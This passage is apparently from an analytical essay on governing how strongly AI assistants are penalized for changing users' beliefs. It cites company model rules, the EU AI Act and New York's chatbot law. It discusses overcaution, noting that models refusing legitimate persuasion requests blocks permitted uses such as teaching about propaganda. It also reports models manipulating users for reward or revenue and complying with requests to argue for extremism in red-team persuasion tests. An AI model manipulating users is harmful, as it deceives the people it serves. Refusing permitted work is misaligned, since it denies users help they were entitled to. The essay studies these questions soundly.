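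In shopping, k can be fairly high even though neither error matters much. Buying the wrong novel does little harm, and a customer can often return it, but failing to hear about a novel does even less harm, since there are plenty of other ways to find one. For loans, gambling and retirement savings, k is higher still, because gloss may last for years and the money may be gone by the time it fades. The large effects in DeepMind's finance experiments are a reason for particular care there.

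Some economists would object that persuading people to want new things is often a service to them. John Kenneth Galbraith argued in 1958 that producers create the wants they then satisfy, so satisfying them is worth less than it appears. Friedrich Hayek replied that people also learn from others to want literature and music, and nobody thinks those wants unimportant. Hayek is right that a taste isn't worthless just because other people's efforts produced it. But a shopping assistant's commission is a good reason to be stricter with it than with a music teacher, who doesn't usually earn more when a student comes to prefer one composer.

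### An assistant that belongs to all three domains

The table sets out how each feature affects the balance.

| | Health | Politics | Commerce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | High for both errors, so k could go either way | Small for each person, which lowers k | Low for both errors in most shopping; raises k for savings and debt |
| Reversibility | Delusions and missed treatment can both do lasting harm | Opinions drift back, but votes stand, which raises k before an election | Returns lower k; faults that stay hidden raise it |
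| Agreement on improvement | Fairly wide, which usually lowers k; contested for weight and end-of-life care | Very little, so k itself is contested | Customers' satisfaction is the usual standard, but persuasion can produce it |
| Conflict of interest | Depends on who pays; raises the base rate where dependence is profitable | Depends on the owner's politics; raises the base rate | Almost always present; raises the base rate |
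| Effects on third parties | On both sides, as with vaccination | Everyone lives with the result, which raises k | Mostly rival sellers, which raises k slightly |
| Overall | Low or moderate k, very high stakes | Low k for arguments a user requests, high k for one-sided arguments at scale | Fairly high k, usually low stakes |

Real products can span more than one of these domains. Suppose a woman who sleeps badly consults a health assistant made by a company that also sells supplements. The assistant could advise her to stop drinking coffee after lunch, which earns the company nothing, or recommend the company's sleep tablets at $30 a month.

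A single penalty can stop the wrong influence. Suppose the coffee advice adds 1 unit of value, through her later satisfaction, for each unit it changes her preferences, while the sales pitch for the tablets adds 5 because the objective also counts revenue. Any λ between 1 and 5 would then stop the advice and allow the sales pitch. The company could set λ at 0.5 for advice and 6 for sales, or it could remove revenue from the assistant's objective. The second option is simpler and harder to evade, since the assistant would no longer gain from disguising a sale as advice.

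The gloss of supplements may also never wear off. Sleep often improves by itself, so a woman who starts sleeping better can't tell whether the tablets helped. In the model's terms, ρ is close to zero, which is where the platform's knowledge harms users most. Meanwhile, she may put off seeing a doctor about the real cause of her poor sleep.

The assistant could affect politics if it learns that tablets sell better to people who distrust their doctors. In DeepMind's policy experiments, making people doubt their usual sources was one of the tactics associated with changes in belief. Customers who stop believing health agencies may also stop vaccinating their children and start voting differently, and tablet sales figures would show none of this.

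Assigning commissions at random would show whether the assistant favors particular brands, but not whether it recommends too many supplements, because the company profits from all of them. To test for that, an auditor would have to compare the assistant with an otherwise identical one that has nothing to sell, and count how often each tells people to skip the tablets and cut down on coffee.

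## Who should set the balance

An auditor who compares the supplement company's assistant with one that has nothing to sell will find some difference, and somebody then has to decide how much evidence is enough to call it manipulation. Philosophers of science call the chance of getting such a decision wrong *inductive risk*, and many hold that weighing it involves both value and technical judgments.

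Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that because evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, a scientist who accepts one has judged the evidence strong enough, and that how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. He wrote that we would want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The threshold rule for influences requires the same kind of judgment, since nobody can apply it without choosing a value for k.

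Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. Here, engineers would measure the error rates at each penalty strength, and someone else would use the results to choose k. This division of labor is useful but incomplete, for a reason Heather Douglas gave in 2000. She discussed pathologists who examined liver slides from rats exposed to dioxin and had to decide whether borderline growths were cancerous. Calling them cancerous protects the public but costs industry money, and calling them harmless does the opposite, so either choice puts a value judgment into the data before anyone calculates a probability.

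People who label transcripts face the same choice. Suppose they find 50 clearly manipulative influences among the thousand in the earlier example, and another 30 that could go either way. Counting the 30 as manipulative raises the base rate from 5% to 8%. This makes the system stricter without anyone having discussed k. With k = 9, it should now block an influence whose score is at least 1.3 times as likely for manipulation as for legitimate change, down from 2.1 times.

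Expertise in machine learning doesn't entitle anyone to set the penalty alone. A suitable decision-maker would be able to see both missed manipulation and blocked legitimate change, benefit from neither, and be accountable to someone for the result, but no candidate meets all three conditions.

### What developers can see

Developers have the best view of how people use their models. For *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, analyzed 250,000 conversations from a single week, which nobody outside the company could have done. About 5.75% of US conversations in its consumer app touched on politics, policy or social issues, and about 0.01% included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for.

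Counting what users ask for doesn't reveal missed manipulation or blocked legitimate change. Only the developer can compare users of lightly and heavily penalized systems, and it has little reason to do so unless it expects to benefit from the result.

Developers can profit from both errors. A company that sells subscriptions earns more when a lonely user can't stop talking to its chatbot, but it suffers when a newspaper reports that the chatbot drew someone into a delusion. Newspapers are unlikely to report that a chatbot failed to mention a man's smoking. The company may therefore be lenient where influence makes money and strict where it only risks bad publicity, and neither setting necessarily reflects what its users would choose.

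### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the October 29, 2026 version has five core values, including human agency, meaning people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Users and developers may explicitly ask the model to take a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer such a request from a guess about what they want to hear.

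Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage on people who may later regret a decision, such as sending an angry email. The model may point out what the user has overlooked and help them reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made. Under this rule, a developer can use a preference-dynamics model's forecast of regret as a reason for the AI to raise the subject, but not to act on the user's behalf.

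The October 2025 version, which has more detailed examples, forbids OpenAI's models from pursuing their own agenda by steering users (OpenAI, 2025). It counts psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts and leaving out viewpoints as steering. It also counts refusing to engage with controversial topics, on the grounds that refusal implicitly endorses the status quo. If a user writes that taxes are bad and asks the model to change his mind, the model should argue the other side, and it breaks the rules if it replies that it isn't there to convince him. OpenAI notes on this example that "most persuasion is permitted by request". The company therefore recognizes both missed manipulation and blocked legitimate change as errors.

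These rules also settle some of the hard cases, perhaps unintentionally. A user's later instruction overrides an earlier one, so if Alice asks for help resisting fast food and later orders some, her order prevails. OpenAI also lets a company that builds on its models have them argue against affirmative action, while acknowledging that users may not know the company has changed the default. A user who believes she is hearing a neutral answer hasn't agreed to hear one side. OpenAI relies partly on its usage policies to deal with intentional deception of this kind, which means catching the company afterwards.

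Anthropic's equivalent document, its January 2026 constitution, limits Claude to legitimate means of changing people's minds, such as evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments. Claude may appeal to emotions where the appeal is accurate and relevant, but may not exploit psychological weaknesses. The constitution also suggests that something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. This is close to Strudler's test of whether an influence would still work on a person who understood it.

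Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character. An outsider can more easily check whether a model followed a rule, such as one requiring it to argue the other side when asked. A general standard is more likely to cover a manipulative method that nobody thought to list, but it leaves more room to argue about whether the model met it.

Both companies restrict methods of influence but not the size of the resulting change, which fits what respect for autonomy seems to require. Neither specifies how heavily to weigh missed manipulation against blocked legitimate change. A release manager can't work out from a rule against manipulation whether one manipulative reply in 10,000 is too many, or how many bland answers to accept to halve that rate. Both companies also admit that their models fall short. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic promises to be open about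 where Claude's behavior departs from the company's intentions, for example in the reports it publishes with new models.

The rules also change often. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an update on August 18, 2026 that clarified how models should handle relationships with teenagers. The reorganized version followed ten weeks later. Publishing the rules lets critics compare versions, as Mowshowitz did, but users who dislike a change can only complain or leave.

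### A threshold for severe manipulation

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets critical capability levels, the points at which a model's abilities could lead to severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. King describes an exploratory level for a narrower danger, harmful manipulation. It covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behavior in direct conversation, possibly causing severe harm.

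This threshold leaves most missed manipulation to other rules. The threshold concerns deliberate misuse, so it may not cover a system that converts Bob because doing so raises its reward. A bookshop's chatbot could also steer millions of readers towards sponsored novels without coming near severe harm.

Deciding whether a model has reached the level also involves inductive risk. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) discusses Google's own tests of Gemini 3 Pro. Google found that the model tried to manipulate people more often than earlier models did, but saw no evidence that it was more effective. The average odds of changing someone's belief had roughly doubled since Gemini 2.5, but some error bars covered nearly the whole chart, and the study had too few participants to rule out chance.

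A company that waits for a statistically significant result before acting has decided that a false alarm is worse than missed manipulation. In a small study, a company following that rule can fail to act on even a doubling. A company more worried about missing manipulation would have recruited more participants, or treated the doubling as real until further tests showed otherwise. Both policies are compatible with the data, and choosing between them means choosing a value for k.

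### Settings that differ and drift

In a report from the research group FAR.AI, Kowal and colleagues also test models by instructing them to persuade someone of a claim and recording whether they try. The topics range from whether cake is better than pie to recruitment for terrorism. In the first published results, from August 2025, even the most cautious model attempted persuasion in about a quarter of the plainly harmful cases.

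In February 2026 the researchers repeated the test on newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 attempted harmful persuasion close to 0% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro agreed to almost every request, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had agreed to 35%. When the researchers removed two sentences from the instructions, one of which described the task as a research study, Gemini 3 Pro still agreed to 75%. Its rate also fell from about 90% to about 25% when they switched it from low to high reasoning, a setting that most people would adjust for speed or cost.

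Newer releases have replaced all of these models, so the figures are not a current ranking of the companies. But they show that companies can have very different settings at the same time, and that one company's setting can change sharply between releases. It seems unlikely that anyone at Google decided that its new model should be more willing to argue for atrocities. A business that upgraded its chatbot from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro would have got a much more lenient setting without anyone choosing it.

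Lower compliance rates aren't always better. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 began refusing 15 to 20% of requests to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control of AI, while earlier models had refused almost none. Kowal and colleagues count this as progress, but such refusals can also block minor legitimate uses, such as a teacher's request for a convincing example to use in a lesson on propaganda.

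### Letting users choose

Users suffer from both errors and profit from neither, which gives them the strongest claim to decide. A developer could offer a control with a few positions, from an assistant that challenges its user freely to one that hardly tries to change anyone. (The penalty acts during training, so the developer would need a separate model for each position, or one model that responds reliably to an instruction about strength.)

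But users have trouble telling when they have been manipulated or when a legitimate change has been blocked, and a system that has manipulated someone may also be able to persuade them to choose a looser setting. A companion app could tell a lonely man that the strict setting keeps it from being itself with him, and he might well believe it.

One reply is to make tightening the control immediate and loosening it slow. British gambling rules do this for deposit limits that gamblers set themselves. A site must lower a limit as soon as it can, but it must wait 24 hours before raising one, and the customer must then confirm the increase. The delay gives a passing urge time to fade. For example, if the wish to loosen the control halves every week, an eighth of it remains after three weeks.

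This works only if the system doesn't bring up the subject in the meantime. A companion app that mentions the setting every evening can keep the user's wish from fading. The developer would have to forbid the system to discuss the setting except to answer direct questions, and the request should lapse unless the user confirms it at the end of that time.

Delay is much weaker against lasting change, because Bob, once converted, will still want conspiracy theories in three weeks or three months. Letting users tighten the penalty immediately isn't always safe either. If the penalty measures distance from a user's current preferences, Bob can protect his new beliefs by choosing the strictest setting, and the assistant will then avoid everything that might bring him back. A depressed man could do the same to stop a therapy chatbot from questioning his view of himself.

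Delay also has a drawback for people with good reasons to loosen the control. A smoker who is ready to hear about quitting today may not be ready in three weeks. A better design would delay changes to the standing setting but not single requests. The smoker could ask for the case against smoking and get it at once, as OpenAI's rules allow for the man who dislikes taxes, but he would have to wait to change how the assistant treats him every day.

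Even a well-designed control leaves much of the power with the developer, since most people never change a default setting.

### The EU's law tolerates many misses

Legislators answer to voters and courts, which makes them more accountable than developers, and they can impose rules on companies that would rather not have any. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has prohibited some AI manipulation since February 2025. A regulator has to establish all of the following:

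- The system used subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Their aim or effect was to materially distort someone's behavior.
- They did so by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision.
- The person took a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken.
- The result caused, or was reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

A test with five parts will miss many violations. If a regulator could prove each part in 80% of the cases where it was true, and the parts were independent, it would prove all five in only about a third of the cases that broke the law. The test also excludes manipulation that does only modest harm, such as a chatbot persuading someone to buy a sponsored novel. It very probably excludes a feed that makes its readers more partisan over two years, because it would be hard to identify a particular decision or a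 significant harm.

The European Commission's guidelines, published in February 2025, don't bind the courts, but they show how the Commission reads the article. They exclude "lawful persuasion" from the prohibition, which they describe as influence that is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people able to judge it. An appeal to emotion can still count as lawful persuasion. The guidelines extend the prohibition to systems that pick up manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it, which matters for systems like the one that converts Bob. The Act's preamble protects ordinary advertising and psychological treatment that follows medical standards.

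The EU AI Act's drafters accepted that their ban would miss many cases of manipulation in order to limit how much legitimate change it blocked. That is sensible for a criminal-style prohibition with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide revenue. But the ban can't be the only protection, because most of the manipulation that ordinary users meet will do too little harm to any one of them for the ban to apply.

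### New York's law blocks more

New York made nearly the opposite choice for children. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on October 28, 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), lists twelve kinds of unsafe feature. Several involve content that nearly everyone would keep from children, such as the promotion of suicide. Others involve methods, including flattery, emotional appeals, claims to be human, and encouragement to keep conversations secret. Another covers outputs that put user engagement ahead of the system's safety guardrails.

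Unlike the EU's article, the statute doesn't require harm, so a company breaks the law by providing the feature even if no child is worse off. The law also applies well beyond companion apps, because its definition covers generative AI that holds an ongoing, adaptive conversation. It exempts customer service, and tools for research, technical help or efficiency, but only if they can't respond on other topics. A general assistant that helps with homework isn't exempt.

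In effect, the statute treats users as minors until the company has shown otherwise. It defines a "covered minor" as someone the company actually knows to be under 18, which on its own would give companies a reason not to ask users' ages. But it also forbids the listed features unless the company has used an approved method to determine that the user isn't a minor. A user's own declaration is enough to show that they are under 18, but not that they are an adult. Until the attorney general's detailed rules are in force, companies have to offer more than one way of checking age, including at least one that doesn't depend on government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the company.

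This default protects children who lie about their age, but it burdens adults who don't want their age checked, including people who use a chatbot because they want to discuss something in private.

For the children themselves, the most doubtful provision is the limit on memory. A chatbot may not use what a child told it about health, well-being or personal matters more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. In an example Brinsa repeats from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar with peanuts in it. The chatbot might not be allowed to use what she said to warn her. Worse, read literally, the provision would also stop a chatbot from taking into account on Tuesday the suicidal thoughts a boy described on Monday, and another provision would stop it from asking, unprompted, how he feels.

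Listing features without asking what they are for leads to the most serious kind of blocked legitimate influence. Memory helps a companion app foster dependence, but it also helps a tutor remember which pupil is frightened of exams.

The penalties make overblocking more likely. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 for each violation, while a company that makes its chatbot useless to children faces no fine. If a warm remark to a pupil were worth 10 cents to a company, and the state penalized one prohibited remark in 10,000 at the maximum, the expected fine for a prohibited remark would be $2.50. The company would then do better to drop any remark with more than a 4% chance of counting as flattery. If the state penalized one in 1,000, the threshold would fall to 0.4%. Brinsa notes that the law may apply to even a single unexpected output, whereas under California's SB 1119 companies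 generally have to take reasonable measures, assess risks and submit to audits. California's approach gives a careful company some room for error but lets more misses go unpunished.

The debate over the New York bill also shows that legislators find the harm from allowing a chatbot easier to see than the benefit lost by restricting one, since no parent could testify about help their child would later miss because of the law. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, the bill's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, argued that lawmakers had to prevent deaths like that of Adam Raine, a teenager whose family blames ChatGPT for his suicide. The Assembly passed the bill unanimously.

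That argument came mainly from business. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, which criticized an earlier draft, the Business Council of New York State warned that the bill would cut minors off from educational uses of AI. The Council's members had money at stake, so legislators had reason to discount its warning, but the peanut example suggests it was partly right.

Legislators have a personal stake in how strongly AI is penalized for political persuasion. A strong penalty tends to preserve the opinions people already hold, and legislators won their seats under those opinions. They can therefore be trusted much more to set the penalty for flattering children than the one for persuading voters.

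### Professions and the public

Psychologists, doctors and teachers have long had to influence people without exploiting them, and their rules seem to limit the methods they use more than how much people change. The American Psychological Association's ethics code requires informed consent to therapy and forbids psychologists to exploit their patients. It also requires them to end therapy once a patient clearly no longer needs it or is being harmed by it. The code doesn't limit how much a patient may change. A rule about ending treatment would suit a therapy chatbot well, since a company that sells subscriptions has a financial incentive to continue.

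Members of these professions see the effects of both errors, because they treat people who have been manipulated and people who have gone without help. This makes them good judges of borderline transcripts. They also have a conflict of interest, because a chatbot that treats depression competes with therapists, and a professional body may easily conclude that only its members should be allowed to challenge a patient. Such a body can discipline its members, but it has no power over a software company unless a legislature grants it.

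Experts can't supply a view of how bad the two errors are, but public deliberation could. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on the result. OpenAI has tried something similar. McKay's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* covers the February 2025 version of the spec, for which about 1,000 people reviewed the behavior of OpenAI's models and proposed rules. They weren't a representative sample, but their comments led to some changes.

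Neither exercise asked people to set a cost ratio, and asking about k in the abstract would probably produce meaningless answers. A panel could instead compare pairs of cases. Its members might hear from someone whom a chatbot drew into a delusion and someone whom a chatbot helped out of depression, then say how many such recoveries they would give up to prevent one such delusion. Panels in different countries might well give different answers, which would be useful to know.

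A randomly chosen panel has no stake in the result. But whoever writes the cases has a good deal of influence over the panel's answer, and a developer that pays for a panel can ignore its findings. The findings would carry more weight if the developer had to publish them and explain any departure from them.

### A minimum, a default and a choice

These groups can share the job in layers. The law would set a minimum level of protection, developers would choose a default at or above it, and users could adjust the setting within limits. OpenAI already layers the instructions to its models this way. It sets boundaries, businesses that build on its models direct them within those boundaries, and users direct them within whatever room is left. With a legal minimum, a legislature would set the outer boundary, so a company couldn't change it in an update.

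The value of a minimum depends on how likely people are to be talked into a bad setting. Suppose three equally large groups of users have cost ratios of 3, 15 and 60, and each group can choose the lenient, middle or strict penalty from the thousand-influence example. The table shows the total harm if every group picks its best setting, and the total if the system talks the group with the highest ratio into the loosest setting available.

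| | Every group chooses well | The group most at risk loosens its setting |
|---|---|---|
| No legal minimum | 854 | 1,543 |
| Minimum at the middle setting | 900 | 1,065 |
| Minimum at the strict setting | 1,335 | 1,335 |
| The middle setting for everyone | 1,065 | 1,065 |

A legal minimum at the middle setting adds 46 units of harm when everyone chooses well, because the first group would have preferred the lenient penalty. It prevents 478 units when the group most at risk gives way. On these invented numbers, the minimum is worthwhile if the chance of that group giving way is above about 9%. A minimum at the strict setting results in more harm than one at the middle setting in either case. When everyone chooses well, it also results in more harm than giving everyone the middle setting. The table therefore supports a legal minimum only at the middle setting.

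The legal minimum should apply to methods. A law could forbid an assistant from lying, threatening, hiding who pays for its advice or exploiting distress, and a developer could add a light penalty on distance as a further safeguard. A legal minimum on λ would achieve little, because a company could meet it by rescaling its reward, without strengthening the penalty's effect.

A minimum penalty alone also guards only against missed manipulation. A developer that wants to avoid trouble can set its default penalty far above the minimum, and users may be unable to lower it. The arrangement therefore needs a maximum too, at least where people depend on one assistant for important information. For example, a health assistant might have to tell a smoker honestly what smoking does to him, however strict its developer's penalty. This requirement would be harder to enforce than a ban on lying, because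 an assistant can omit information in many ways.

The middle layer usually contains two companies, one that trains the model and one that builds a product on it. The product company may earn a commission, like the seller of sleep tablets. It should be able to tighten the default on its own, but it should have to tell users when it loosens the default or instructs the assistant to argue for one side.

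The arrangement leaves the most questions open in politics. A user can choose how much political argument she wants to hear, but she can't consent for the other people her vote affects, and the legislature isn't a neutral judge of what they would accept. An independent body, like the commissions that run elections in some countries, might set the part of the minimum that covers politics. It would have to decide what counts as treating both sides fairly, and both would dispute its answer.

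Jurisdictions will also choose different minimums. A company with users in the EU, New York and California may find it cheaper to train one model that satisfies the strictest rule than to keep three. If New York's rule on flattery were the strictest, it would then govern conversations in places whose voters had no say in it. If the company keeps three models, someone has to test each one after every release, because Gemini's swings show that last year's result may no longer hold.

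The arrangement also gives no one a reason to look for blocked legitimate change, which produces few complaints. A law could require large developers to publish estimates of both error rates for each major release, using trials in which some consenting adults use a version of the AI with a lighter penalty. The law would still have to specify who labels borderline transcripts, because their decisions would shift both estimates.
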